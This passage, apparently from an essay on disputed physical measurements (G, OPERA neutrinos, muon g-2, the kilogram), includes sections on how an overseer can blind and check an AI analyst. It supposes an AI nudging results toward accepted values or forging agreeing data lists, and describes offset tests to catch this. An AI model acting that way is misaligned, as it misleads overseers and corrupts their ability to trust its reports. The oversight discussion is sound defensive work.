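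Kumar also found a pattern in the gap between the methods. The twist method gives the higher G with both materials, by 57 ppm for copper and 150 ppm for sapphire. Sapphire is less than half as dense as copper, so its gravitational torque is 45 percent as large. A fixed false torque of about 1.9 piconewton metres would account for both gaps, because it is a larger fraction of the smaller signal. An error proportional to the signal, such as one from a badly calibrated voltmeter, fits much worse (χ² of 12.1 compared with 1.1, where about 3 is expected). Kumar treats the four torque differences as independent, although they come from one apparatus, and cannot say what causes the false torque or which method it affects. The explanation could be tested by moving the masses to double the gravitational torque, which should halve the gap between the methods if the explanation is right.

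The false torque would have been much harder to spot with copper alone. The team found the clue by changing something that alters the size of the signal but should not affect the result. An overseer can ask an AI system for the same kind of test.

None of this explains the gap with BIPM. A 250 ppm error would require a false torque of nearly 8 piconewton metres in BIPM's experiment, more than five times NIST's estimate for the gas effect. Schlamminger told The Debrief that the gas probably does not account for the whole difference, but that he knows little about the temperature differences or the vacuum in BIPM's laboratory. The new result is about one sigma below the recommended 6.67430 ± 0.00015, which makes an error at BIPM the more likely explanation, though no one has found one.

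There is a remote possibility that new physics explains the disagreement between the measurements. In Hunt's *A new experiment deepens the mystery over gravitational constant, Big G*, Ian Robinson of Britain's National Physical Laboratory says it is much more likely that small, obscure effects have biased some of the results. In Live Science's *Why can't we figure out how strong gravity is?*, Schlamminger says that the stated uncertainties may be a little too small, because small uncertainties make experimenters famous.

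### What blinding removes

A blinded result is a sum of four parts:

blinded value = true value + systematic error + random error + secret offset

Opening the envelope removes the blinding offset but does not change the systematic error. If BIPM had blinded its experiments, an unnoticed gas torque would have biased the result just as much.

Blinding does remove the temptation to stop too early, as Einstein and de Haas did. *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* mentions that some measurements from two particle colliders agreed with accepted theory more closely than their uncertainties should have allowed, which is a possible sign of this bias in more recent work.

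It is unclear how much damage this bias has done. *Blind analysis in Physics experiments (2023)* points out that jumps in the accepted values of four quantities coincided with large improvements in accuracy. New techniques would explain the jumps without any bias. The paper also warns that blinding can seriously hamper the search for systematic errors, since an odd final value is sometimes the first sign that something is broken.

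According to *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results (2020)*, particle physicists must agree before unblinding to accept the result without changing any step of the analysis, or the procedure is not fully blind. By that standard NIST's measurement was only partly blind, because the team more than doubled the uncertainty after seeing the result. The change was reasonable, and it made the disagreement with BIPM look less severe. Outsiders would have found the change easier to accept if the team had decided how to treat scatter among its data sets before opening the envelope.

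### Blinding an AI analyst

Blinding can still work on an AI analyst that has read the accepted value of G many times and can't be made to forget it. Schlamminger knew the expected value too, and the secret number worked because it kept him from telling how far his own result was from that value. The AI analyst must also be unable to work out the offset.

Somebody other than the analyst has to alter the data, as *Flexible Yet Fair* points out for psychology experiments. If the analyst is an AI system, this data manager has to alter the data before they reach any computer the system can use, and keep the original weighing records where the system can't access them. A second copy of the same model with access to both sets of files would not be a safe data manager.

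The offset has to range over several hundred ppm. BIPM's result is about 200 ppm from those of the other laboratories, so if Abbott's number had shifted G by at most 20 ppm, anyone could have seen whether the new result favoured BIPM or the others. But the offset can't be too large, because an AI system that has a cylinder's dimensions and the density of copper can estimate the mass and detect a number that is badly off.

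An AI system can also try thousands of versions of an analysis in an afternoon and see which way the result moves. *Considerations in the Interpretation of Cosmological Anomalies (2014)* suggests adding a second hidden offset to conceal these relative changes. The overseer should have the AI system submit its final code before unblinding, and have someone else run that code on the true data.

AI analysts allow one test that would be far too expensive with people. An overseer could give the same data to 100 separate copies of an AI system, each with a different secret offset, and then subtract the offsets from their answers. If the copies analysed the data honestly, the corrected answers will not depend on the offsets. If every copy nudged its visible result towards 6.67430, a copy with an offset of +300 ppm will be about 300 ppm too low after the correction, and one with −300 ppm will be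 too high. The overseer can see this without knowing the true value of G or as much physics as the AI system. The test fails only if the copies can discover their offsets.

However, all 100 copies may make the same mistake. They have learned from the same papers which corrections a torsion balance needs, and no paper before 2024 included the gas torque. Blinding hides the expected answer from an AI system, but the system still relies on the usual methods and can miss any effect they leave out.

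### Replication in psychology, medicine and the social sciences

In other fields, replication has more often cast doubt on whether an effect exists at all. For *Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science* (2015), the Open Science Collaboration, a group of about 270 researchers, repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals. They used the original materials when possible and asked the original authors to review their plans. 97 percent of the original studies had reported a statistically significant result, meaning that a result that strong would arise by chance less than 5 percent of the time if there were no effect. Only 36 percent of the replications did, and their average effect was half as large.

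Critics objected that some replications had used different kinds of participants or settings from the original studies. Klein and colleagues tested this explanation in *Many Labs 2* (2018) by repeating 28 psychological findings with more than 15,000 people in 36 countries. Fifteen findings held up. The others mostly failed everywhere, so differences between participants explained little about why they failed.

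Results from famous journals did not replicate much better. Camerer and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, with samples about five times as large as the originals. Thirteen succeeded, again with effects about half the original size on average. Before the results were known, other researchers bet on them in a prediction market and were good at predicting which experiments would fail. This suggests that experts can recognise doubtful claims in their own field without repeating the work.

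In laboratory biology, even repeating the experiments proved difficult. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 papers and had finished 50 by 2021. None of the 193 was described in enough detail for the team to plan a repeat from the paper alone. The median effect in the replications was 85 percent smaller than in the originals. In 2025 the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative reported on 47 experiments by Brazilian biomedical laboratories. Between 15 and 45 percent of them replicated, depending on the criterion.

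SCORE, the largest replication project so far in the social and behavioural sciences, reported its results in 2026. Its researchers tested claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. About half of the papers replicated, and the median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

### Why these studies fail

Small samples and selective reporting can produce this pattern without any faulty instrument. Suppose a treatment improves a test score by 0.2 standard deviations, and many teams each test it on two groups of 50 people. The standard uncertainty of each team's estimate is √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.2. To be statistically significant, an estimate has to exceed 1.96 × 0.2 = 0.39, almost twice the true effect. About 17 percent of the teams will get an estimate that large by chance. If journals publish only those results, the average published effect will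 be 0.50, two and a half times the true effect.

A replication team then uses groups of 250, which gives an uncertainty of 0.09. On average it will find the true effect of 0.2, which looks like a steep decline from 0.50 even though nobody has made a measurement mistake. The replication has about a 39 percent chance of producing no significant result when the effect is real, so a single failure doesn't prove the original claim false.

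More data solve this problem, but they would not have helped BIPM. Its second experiment reproduced its first to within 7 ppm, and if both contained the same systematic error, a third would probably have contained it too. Only another laboratory produced a different answer, and the disagreement did not show where the error was. Selective reporting also nearly always makes effects look too large, so a reader can discount them in advance, whereas nobody can say beforehand whether an unknown systematic error has made G too high or too low.

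An AI system that learns from journals inherits both problems. In psychology it reads only the 17 percent of studies that succeeded, so reading more papers makes it more confident in an exaggerated effect. It could partly correct for this by giving more weight to large samples and to studies whose researchers committed in advance to publishing whatever they found. An overseer should also expect the system to be right fairly often when it says a published effect is too large. Given SCORE's results, a starting figure near 50 percent is more sensible for a social science finding than the 1 percent used earlier for a physical constant. The overseer can settle an important case by paying for a larger sample.

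The missing information about G may not exist in any paper. An AI system that had read everything about BIPM's experiment could have noticed, as physicists did, that its value was high, and might have suggested that residual gas could twist the strip. It could not have calculated the size of the effect at BIPM, because that depends on temperature differences inside the vacuum chamber, and even the team that inherited the apparatus knows little about them years later.

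## Faster-than-light neutrinos and the muon's magnetism: two challenges to accepted theory that dissolved

The dispute over G concerns the size of one number, but in two other cases careful measurements seemed to contradict a theory that nearly all physicists rely on. In 2011 a team in Italy reported neutrinos travelling faster than light, which special relativity rules out. And for more than twenty years, measurements of the magnetism of the muon, a heavy relative of the electron, disagreed with the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and forces. Both conflicts have since gone away. The neutrino experiment had a fault. The muon experiment was sound, and physicists revised the accepted calculation of what the Standard Model predicts.

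### How OPERA timed the neutrinos

Neutrinos have almost no mass and pass through rock nearly unhindered. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, made them by firing protons at a graphite target and sent the beam 730 km through the Earth's crust to the Gran Sasso laboratory, under a mountain in central Italy. The team running OPERA, one of several detectors there, had built it to see neutrinos change from one type into another, and measured their speed as an extra.

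Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011), in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector*, put the distance at 731,278.0 metres, give or take 20 centimetres. Light would take 2,439,281 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) to travel that far and 0.7 nanoseconds to cover 20 centimetres, so the uncertainty in the distance was not a serious worry. The team compared times at the two ends using identical GPS receivers and atomic clocks. The Swiss metrology institute calibrated them, and its German counterpart independently checked the timing link.

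The departure time was harder. Each pulse of protons lasted 10,500 nanoseconds, and nobody could tell which proton had produced a given neutrino. The team therefore recorded the shape of each pulse and compared the summed shape, w(t), with the arrival times of about 16,000 neutrinos. It looked for the shift δt that made the two match best, by maximising

L(δt) = w(t₁ + δt) × w(t₂ + δt) × w(t₃ + δt) × …

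Here t₁, t₂ and so on are the arrival times minus the time light would have taken. For neutrinos moving at the speed of light, the best shift is zero.

The analysts blinded themselves by using out-of-date calibration values from 2006, which made the neutrinos appear 1,048.5 nanoseconds early. Putting in the current values reduced this by 987.8 nanoseconds to 60.7, about the time light takes to travel 18 metres. The stated uncertainties were 6.9 nanoseconds for random error and 7.4 for systematic error, which made the early arrival a six-sigma result.

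### The checks OPERA passed

The team looked hard for a mistake. It compared day with night and summer with the other seasons, and found no significant difference. It ran its fitting method on 100 simulated data sets with a known shift, and recovered the shift to within 0.3 nanoseconds. It also got the same result from neutrinos that struck the detector as from those that struck the rock in front of it.

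Critics could still suspect an error from the long pulses, because the result depended on matching their shape. In October and November 2011, CERN sent pulses only 3 nanoseconds long, spaced widely enough that each neutrino could be traced to its pulse. OPERA detected 20 usable neutrinos, which arrived 62.1 ± 3.7 nanoseconds earlier than light would have. The revised main analysis found an early arrival of 57.8 nanoseconds, with a significance of 6.2 sigma.

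These checks ruled out several plausible errors. But they all took their arrival times from the same underground clock, so none could reveal an error in that clock.

### The missing energy loss

Within about a week, physicists outside the experiment found a reason to doubt the result without examining the detector. In *New Constraints on Neutrino Velocities*, Cohen and Glashow (2011) argued that neutrinos this fast would have lost much of their energy on the way. An electrically charged particle that moves through water faster than light does in water gives off a glow called Cherenkov radiation. A neutrino has no charge, but it interacts through the weak force, so if it outran light in empty space, it could lose energy by creating pairs of electrons and positrons (the electron's antiparticle).

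They defined δ = (v² − c²)/c², which for OPERA's speed is about 5 × 10⁻⁵. Pair creation becomes possible above an energy of 2mₑ/√δ, where mₑ is the electron's mass in energy units. That is about 0.14 GeV, far below the beam's average of 17 GeV. (A GeV, or billion electronvolts, is the usual unit of energy for such particles.) The rate of loss rises with the sixth power of the energy, so a neutrino that starts with energy E₀ arrives with an energy E given by

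1/E⁵ = 1/E₀⁵ + 1/E_T⁵

where E_T is 12.5 GeV for OPERA's speed and distance. A neutrino that sets out with 40 GeV should arrive with just under 12.5, and one that sets out with 10 should arrive with about 9.4. Yet OPERA's first paper included a group of high-energy neutrinos with an average of 42.9 GeV. The evidence against the claim was already in the paper that made it.

Antonello, Aprili and colleagues (2011), in *A search for the analogue to Cherenkov radiation by high energy neutrinos*, tested the argument on data from ICARUS, another detector at Gran Sasso in the same beam. They pointed out that the formula is only a rough guide, because a neutrino would lose about three quarters of its energy in a single step instead of gradually, so they simulated the whole journey step by step. For one common type of collision, they expected 315 events if the neutrinos lost no energy and 98 if the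 neutrinos were as fast as OPERA reported. They counted 308. At the speed OPERA reported, the detector should also have recorded more than seven million electron-positron pairs, but it recorded none.

The claim could still be defended. *Pair Production Constraints on Superluminal Neutrinos Revisited* (2011) describes a type of model in which the neutrinos would avoid the energy loss. According to *On the generality of the Cohen and Glashow constraints* (2011), avoiding it is difficult without either giving up the conservation of energy and momentum or assuming a very peculiar relation between a neutrino's energy and its speed. This is Duhem's problem again, but anyone who accepted OPERA's result now had to revise a second well-tested principle or adopt a specially built model.

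Neutrinos from a star seen to explode in 1987 were also hard to reconcile with OPERA's result. At the speed OPERA measured, they would have reached the Earth about four years before the star's light, but they arrived only hours before it. These neutrinos had about a thousandth of the energy of CERN's, so for both results to be right, the excess speed would have had to depend strongly on energy. OPERA had seen no such dependence within the much narrower range of energies it measured.

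*Challenges Confronting Superluminal Neutrino Models* (2011) maintains that a theoretical argument can rule out a model but never an experimental result, which only another group's failure to replicate it can do. This is too strict, because Cohen and Glashow combined theory with observations to give good evidence that something had gone wrong with the experiment in Italy, although their argument didn't indicate what.

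### The loose fibre

OPERA's underground clock received its time signal from a GPS receiver on the surface through 8.3 km of optical fibre. The team had to correct for the signal's delay of 40,996 nanoseconds, which it had measured in 2006 by sending signals both ways and again in 2007 by carrying an atomic clock underground. The two methods agreed, and the table of uncertainties included 1 nanosecond for an error in the fibre.

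Between December 2011 and February 2012 the team measured the delay again and found it was about 73 nanoseconds longer than before. A connector was not fully plugged in, so less light got through and the receiver at the far end took longer to react. The clock therefore ran late and recorded each neutrino too early. An oscillator in the master clock was also running at slightly the wrong rate. Physics Today's *CERN issues statement about OPERA neutrino result* (2012) reproduces the 23 February announcement that one fault would exaggerate the effect and the other would reduce it. With both corrected, the neutrinos were early by 6.5 nanoseconds, with random and systematic uncertainties of about 7 and 8 nanoseconds, so the result was consistent with the speed of light.

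The error in the fibre's delay was 73 times its stated uncertainty, although both calibrations had been right when the team made them. Agafonova, Antonioli and colleagues (2012), in *Determination of a time-shift in the OPERA set-up*, determined when the delay had changed. LVD, a third detector, stands about 160 metres from OPERA. The mountain is unusually thin in one direction, so muons from cosmic rays sometimes cross both detectors horizontally. The difference between the two recorded times should stay constant. Data from 306 such muons showed that it shifted by 73 ± 9 nanoseconds in August 2008 and returned to its earlier value after the repair. LVD's three sections had separate clocks, which stayed synchronised throughout, so the change was in OPERA.

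The two teams only had to exchange lists of times. Most of those muons had arrived before September 2011, so anyone with both lists could probably have found the shift before OPERA announced its result.

### ICARUS and the repeat

ICARUS had also timed seven neutrinos from the short pulses of 2011. Antonello, Aprili and colleagues (2012), in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector*, found that they arrived 0.3 nanoseconds early, with uncertainties of 4.9 nanoseconds for random error and 9.0 for systematic error. Seven events were enough to test for the 60-nanosecond gap because it was much larger than these uncertainties.

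The comparison also showed that the fault had to be in equipment only OPERA used. ICARUS relied on the same beam, the same timing equipment at CERN and the same GPS link, and its position came from the same survey, so an error in any of these would have affected both experiments. But ICARUS had its own detector electronics and had calibrated its own fibre in December 2011. The ICARUS result alone could not have ruled out a shared error that happened to cancel a real effect.

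When ICARUS published in March, CERN's research director, Sergio Bertolucci, said the evidence was beginning to point to an artefact (CERN, *ICARUS experiment at Gran Sasso laboratory reports new measurement*, 2012). OPERA's own analyses confirmed both faults at the end of that month. Reich's *Embattled 'Faster-than-Light' Neutrino Experiment Leaders Step Down* reports that OPERA's leaders resigned after a vote of no confidence.

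CERN ran the short pulses again in May 2012 for four detectors. *Precision measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector* (2012) reports 25 neutrinos that arrived an average of 0.10 nanoseconds early, with a systematic uncertainty of 2.39 nanoseconds. LVD recorded 48 neutrinos. The fourth detector, Borexino, was built to study neutrinos from the Sun and needed better timing first, as *Measurement of CNGS muon neutrino speed with Borexino* (2012) explains. On 8 June, less than nine months after the anomaly was announced, CERN updated *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos* to say that all four detectors had measured speeds consistent with the speed of light.

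### The muon: what physicists measure and what they calculate

A muon behaves like a tiny magnet, whose strength physicists express by a number g. In the simplest quantum theory g is exactly 2. Short-lived particles that appear and vanish around the muon raise it by about 0.1 percent, and physicists call half of the excess the anomaly:

a = (g − 2)/2 ≈ 0.00116592

Particles that no one has discovered would contribute too, so a difference between the measured and the calculated anomaly could reveal them.

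To measure it, physicists store muons in a ring-shaped magnet 14 metres across. If g were exactly 2, a muon's magnetism would always keep the same angle to its direction of travel. Because g is slightly larger, the magnetism turns a little faster, at the rate

ω = a × eB/m

where e and m are the muon's charge and mass, and B is the magnetic field. When a muon decays it emits a positron, and the high-energy positrons tend to fly off in the direction of the magnetism. Their number therefore rises and falls at the rate ω. The team counts them, measures B with magnetic probes, and calculates a.

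In 2020 an international group of theorists published a reference prediction that adds the contributions of three forces, given here in units of 10⁻¹¹. Electromagnetism contributes 116,584,719 and the weak force 154. The strong force, which binds quarks together, contributes only about 6,937 but accounts for nearly all of the prediction's uncertainty of 43. Theorists calculate the electromagnetic part as a series of ever smaller corrections, but that method fails for the strong force at low energies.

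They had a way around this. The main strong-force part is related to how often colliding electrons and positrons produce particles made of quarks, which experimenters can measure:

main part = (α²/3π²) ∫ K(s) R(s)/s ds

R(s) is that measured rate at collision energy √s, relative to a simple reference process, α is the fine-structure constant, and K(s) is a known function that gives most of the weight to low energies. Collisions that produce two pions, the lightest such particles, supply almost three quarters of the total. So the theoretical value depended on decades of collider measurements. If those measurements were 3.6 percent too low, the prediction would be too low by about 250 units.

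### How the gap reached five sigma

In 2001 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York measured the muon's magnetic anomaly at 2.6 sigma above the prediction. Later that year two theorists found a wrong sign in one of the prediction's smaller strong-force terms, and the gap fell to 1.6 sigma. It grew again as Brookhaven collected more data. Fermilab, near Chicago, then took over the ring magnet and repeated the experiment with a better beam and new detectors. It blinded the analysis by using a clock whose true rate was secret.

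The table shows the average of all the measurements at each date, in units of 10⁻¹¹. The first three rows use the 2020 prediction.

| Measurements up to | Measured | Calculated | Gap | Sigma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 116,592,089 ± 63 | 116,591,810 ± 43 | 279 | 3.7 |
| 2021 | 116,592,061 ± 41 | 116,591,810 ± 43 | 251 | 4.2 |
| 2023 | 116,592,059 ± 22 | 116,591,810 ± 43 | 249 | 5.1 |
| 2025 | 116,592,072 ± 15 | 116,592,033 ± 62 | 38 | 0.6 |

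Between 2006 and 2023, the gap between the measured and calculated values shrank slightly but grew in sigma, because Fermilab reduced the uncertainty of the measurement. Nobody had reduced the uncertainty of the calculation, which by 2023 was the larger of the two. A better measurement of the muon could not show whether the calculation's stated uncertainty of 43 × 10⁻¹¹ was realistic.

### How the calculation moved

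Physicists can also calculate the strong-force part without using the rates from electron-positron collisions. In a lattice calculation, they replace space and time with a grid of points and solve the equations of the strong force on a supercomputer. For years this method was too imprecise to matter. In 2020 a group named after Budapest, Marseille and Wuppertal posted a calculation with an uncertainty below one percent, and *Nature* published it in April 2021, on the day Fermilab announced its first result. The group's value for the main strong-force part was about 2 percent above the one from collider data, which left a gap of only about 1.5 sigma between theory and experiment.

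One group's calculation was weak grounds for discarding the data from several colliders. Other groups needed years to match its precision, but they could sooner check the contribution from intermediate distances on the grid, which is about a third of the total and much easier to calculate accurately. By 2023 several groups, some using blinded calculations, had obtained nearly the same value for this contribution, and that value disagreed with the collider data by about four sigma.

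In the same year CMD-3, an experiment at a collider in Novosibirsk, published new rates for the production of two pions. They were higher than those of every earlier experiment, including its own predecessor, CMD-2. Used alone, they would have raised the prediction by about 200 units and removed most of the gap. Two of the older experiments, KLOE in Italy and BaBar in California, had already disagreed with each other. The 2020 prediction included an extra uncertainty to cover their disagreement, but it was far too small to cover the difference between CMD-3 and the earlier results.

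Aliberti, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model*, concluded that the collider results now disagreed too much to be averaged. They based the new prediction on lattice calculations alone, which raised it by 223 units, more than five times the uncertainty stated in 2020. A few days later Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb*, published Fermilab's final result, which agreed with its earlier ones and had an uncertainty of 127 parts per billion. The new prediction and the measurement differ by 38 units, well within the uncertainty.

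The gap closed because the predicted value changed. The new prediction is also less precise than the old one, but if the theorists had only enlarged the uncertainty to 62 and kept the old value, the conflict would still have been about four sigma. The agreement is a weaker test of the Standard Model than physicists had hoped for, because the prediction's uncertainty is about four times the measurement's. Unknown particles could still be making a small contribution.

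*Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2026), Fermilab's full account of the experiment, gives the same precision. The inputs still conflict, and the unsolved problem now concerns the electron-positron experiments rather than the muon. Quanta Magazine's *Physicists Solve a Muon Mystery. Now, Old Results Don't Add Up* (2026) reported in July that the older, data-based calculations still seem perfectly valid and that physicists do not know why they differ from the new ones.

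### Who could check what

| Case | Check | Who could do it | Time needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrinos | Energy-loss argument | Anyone with the published paper | About a week | Claim very doubtful |
| Neutrinos | Search for lost energy | ICARUS, with existing data | About a month | No loss |
| Neutrinos | Short pulses | CERN and OPERA | Two months | Early arrival persisted |
| Neutrinos | New measurement of the fibre | OPERA only | Three to five months | Fault found |
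| Neutrinos | Independent timing | ICARUS | Six months | Speed of light |
| Neutrinos | Comparison of cosmic-ray muons | OPERA and LVD, with existing data | Nine months | Fault dated to 2008 |
| Muon | Rechecking the algebra | Any expert theorist | Under a year | Wrong sign found in 2001 |
| Muon | Repeating the measurement | Fermilab, with the old magnet | 20 years | Brookhaven confirmed |
| Muon | Lattice calculation | Groups with supercomputers | Five years from the first precise result to the new prediction | Old prediction too low |
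| Muon | Finding the fault in the collider data | Teams with the original data | Unfinished in July 2026 | Unknown |

The neutrino case ended quickly because a single physical fault, in a cable, explained the result, and the team running the experiment was looking for it. Other experiments in the same beam could also check the measurement. The muon measurement had no such independent check because only one suitable magnet existed, and the error was probably spread over collider experiments that had finished years earlier.

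### If an AI system had made the claims

Suppose an AI system had analysed OPERA's data and reported in November 2011 that neutrinos travel faster than light. It could have cited six-sigma significance, a blinded analysis and a successful test with short pulses. An overseer should still have rejected the claim. Special relativity has passed so many tests that one in a million is a generous starting probability for such a breakdown. At Bailey's rate of 2.4 percent for five-sigma conflicts in particle physics, the result would have raised that probability to only about 1 in 24,000, and the energy-loss argument would have lowered it again.

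The same habit would have misled an overseer about the muon. In 2023, someone who always sides with accepted theory would have wrongly blamed Fermilab, and someone who accepts any five-sigma result would have wrongly announced new particles. The overseer needed to assess the measurement, the calculation and the underlying theory separately. By then two experiments agreed on the measurement, although they shared a magnet, while the lattice results and CMD-3 had given good reasons to distrust the calculation. An overseer should have concluded that the measurement was probably right, but that the five-sigma discrepancy meant little until theorists had settled the prediction.

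A correct revision would have been hard to recognise at first. If an AI system had produced the lattice calculation in 2020, it would have been claiming, based on one enormous computation, that the reference value was 2 percent too low. Few overseers could have repeated the work, but they could have asked for a partial result that others could calculate with less computing, such as the contribution from intermediate distances. An AI system that knows more physics than its overseer can still supply such a result, and several independent groups can test it. The groups should use different code, or they may repeat the same mistake.

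For OPERA, it would have been most useful to ask when the team had last measured each delay. Its published tables gave the size and uncertainty of every correction, but a connector can work loose after a calibration. A list sorted by date, oldest first, would have put the fibre near the top. It was last measured in 2007 and could shift every arrival time by the same amount. The next request would have been for the raw event times, to compare with LVD's. Both requests would have taken a few days' work, and neither requires the overseer to understand neutrinos better than the AI system does. But the overseer would have had to get LVD's times from LVD, because an AI system that supplied both lists could make them agree.

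## The kilogram and the second: how a measurement standard is changed

Physicists settled the neutrino and muon disputes by finding out which number was wrong, but changing a measurement standard requires agreement. Scientists redefined the kilogram in 2019 after twenty years of preparation, and are now seeking agreement on a new definition of the second.

States decide on changes to the International System of Units (SI) by vote at the General Conference on Weights and Measures (CGPM). The International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM), a group of 18 scientists, prepares the resolutions with advice from specialist committees. The CIPM also supervises BIPM, the bureau near Paris that measured G.

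### What it means to fix a constant

Until 1983, physicists measured the speed of light. The CGPM then fixed it at exactly 299,792,458 metres per second and defined the metre as the distance light travels in 1/299,792,458 of a second. Since then, anyone who times a light beam along a bench has been measuring the length of the bench rather than the speed of light. A later resolution on BIPM's website cites the metre as a prominent example of what a definition based on a constant of nature can achieve.

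In 2018 the CGPM also resolved to abolish the old definitions of the base units and fix the Planck constant h at exactly 6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, both from 20 May 2019. A joule-second is a kilogram times a square metre per second. The metre and the second are defined separately, so fixing h defines the kilogram.

This changes what it can mean to claim that h needs revising. In 2011 the recommended value of h was 6.62606957 × 10⁻³⁴. An AI system that called it about 90 parts per billion too low would have been right, and better experiments would have confirmed it. The same claim about today's value cannot be true as stated. It could instead mean that two laboratories have each made a kilogram from h (metrologists call this a realisation) and got different masses, or that one of the physical laws they used is not exact. Different methods rely on different laws, so a flaw in one law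 should appear as a lasting disagreement between the methods.

### The metal prototype

The old kilogram was a platinum-iridium cylinder that BIPM kept in a vault with six official copies. BIPM rarely used it, because handling could wear it down or leave dirt on it. Around 1990, BIPM compared the prototype with its copies and found that most of them had gained about 50 micrograms relative to it in a century, roughly the mass of a fingerprint.

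Nobody knows why the prototype and its copies diverged. A balance measures only the difference in mass between two cylinders, so the prototype may have lost mass, the copies may have gained it, or all of them may have drifted by different amounts. The prototype still weighed exactly one kilogram by definition, so officially everything else had become heavier. Only a comparison with something other than a metal cylinder could show whether the whole collection was drifting.

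### Two routes from h to a mass

The first route is the Kibble balance, which the British physicist Bryan Kibble proposed in 1975. A coil of wire hangs from a balance in a magnetic field. In the first step, a current I through the coil holds up a mass m against gravity g:

mg = BLI

B is the strength of the field and L the length of the wire, and neither can be measured well enough. In the second step, the experimenters remove the mass and move the coil through the same field at speed v, which produces a voltage U = BLv. Dividing one equation by the other removes BL:

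mgv = UI

Two quantum effects relate voltage and electrical resistance to h and the charge of the electron. The charge cancels, which leaves

m = h × k f₁f₂ / (gv)

where f₁ and f₂ are microwave frequencies and k is a known number.

The second route is to count atoms. The team polishes a crystal of silicon into a nearly perfect one-kilogram sphere and measures its volume V with lasers. The atoms sit in cubes of side a, with eight atoms to each cube, so the sphere contains 8V/a³ of them. If one silicon atom is r times as heavy as an electron, the formula for the electron's mass given earlier leads to

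m = (8V/a³) × r × 2hR / (α²c)

Before 2019, experimenters used a known mass to calculate the Planck constant, h, whereas now they use the fixed value of h to calculate an unknown mass. A badly aligned coil can cause errors in the Kibble balance method, and a layer of oxide can cause errors in the silicon sphere method, but neither fault affects both methods.

At first the two methods disagreed by about one part in a million. Much of the disagreement seems to have come from the mix of isotopes in natural silicon, so an international project had spheres made from almost pure silicon-28. Its 2011 value of h had a stated uncertainty of 30 parts per billion, but was still about 180 parts per billion, or about four sigma, above the value that NIST had obtained with a Kibble balance in 2007. The Kibble balances also disagreed with each other, as a British one had given a result about 300 parts per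 billion above NIST's.

### The conditions for a new kilogram

If the CGPM had fixed h at a poor value, every mass in the world would have shifted slightly on the day of the change. The specialist committee for mass therefore wrote down what the experiments had to achieve first. Its 2013 version had four conditions:

- At least three independent experiments, including both Kibble balances and silicon spheres, must give consistent values of h, each with an uncertainty of at most 50 parts per billion.
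- At least one of them must have an uncertainty of at most 20 parts per billion.
- Laboratories must compare the masses used in these experiments as directly as possible with the prototype itself.
- Laboratories must test the procedures for producing the new kilogram and passing it on to users.

The third condition led BIPM to discover an error in its own calibrations. It calibrated other laboratories' masses against a set of working standards, which it had not checked against the prototype for more than twenty years. When it checked them in 2014, it found that its unit of mass was off by 35 micrograms. The working standards had lost mass, probably through wear, so BIPM had been certifying the laboratories' masses as heavier than they were. Canada's national laboratory, NRC, had to lower its new value of h by 35 parts per billion, about twice its stated uncertainty.

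Comparing the Kibble balance with the silicon sphere would not have exposed this error. Both formulas give an h proportional to m, so if both teams rely on the same faulty calibration, both get an h 35 parts per billion too high and still agree. The 2013 conditions were better than a demand for independent methods alone because they also covered the one input the methods shared.

CGPM's *On the future revision of the International System of Units, the SI* (2014) records that the conference had encouraged this research in 1999 and listed the remaining work in 2007. In 2014 the conference decided that the data were still not robust enough to revise the SI.

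These were the main new results by the deadline of 1 July 2017, in parts per billion above or below the value finally adopted. One part per billion of a kilogram is one microgram.

| Team | Method | Difference | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC (Canada) | Kibble balance | −3 | 9 |
| NIST (United States) | Kibble balance | −33 | 13 |
| LNE (France) | Kibble balance | +38 | 57 |
| International silicon project | Silicon sphere | +39 | 12 |
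| NMIJ (Japan) | Silicon sphere | −3 | 24 |

The results easily meet the conditions on uncertainty. Consistency is more doubtful, because the results from NIST and the international silicon project differ by 72 parts per billion, again about four sigma. The Canadian, American and Japanese results agree with one another within two sigma and include both methods, so "at least three" experiments were consistent. But anyone who can choose which three to compare has a good chance of finding agreement. The conditions should have specified how to treat the remaining results. CODATA responded to the conflict by multiplying the uncertainties by 1.7, and the revision went ahead.

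*Open Session to consider the revision of the SI* (Keil, 2018) reports that all the states voting in November 2018 approved the change. Laboratories still disagreed after the vote. A briefing by BIPM (2018) included the question of how anyone can be sure that laboratories' kilograms are correct. The laboratories send masses to BIPM for comparison, but their results still scatter too much for any of them to issue its own kilogram to customers. Since February 2021 they have all used an agreed average instead. The definition of the kilogram is exact, but this average depends on a committee's judgement about conflicting results. It started out 2 micrograms away from the old prototype's kilogram, with an uncertainty of 20 micrograms.

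### Why replace the second

The second is currently defined as 9,192,631,770 cycles of the microwaves that make a caesium atom switch between two states. Optical clocks use visible or ultraviolet light instead. The light in a strontium clock goes through about 429 trillion cycles per second, about 47,000 times as many as the caesium microwaves. If two clocks locate their resonances to within the same number of cycles per second, the one with the higher frequency has the smaller relative error.

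The best caesium clocks have an uncertainty of one or two parts in 10¹⁶, or a second in a few hundred million years. The uncertainty of the best optical clocks is about 100 times smaller. At that level, a clock's height matters because, according to general relativity, raising the clock by a height H speeds it up by a fraction gH/c², about one part in 10¹⁸ per centimetre.

Physicists can't measure an optical clock's frequency in cycles per second as accurately as the clock runs, because the caesium second isn't precise enough. They can measure the ratio of two optical clocks' frequencies much more accurately, because the ratio doesn't depend on the length of the second. These ratios are the main evidence that optical clocks are as accurate as their makers say.

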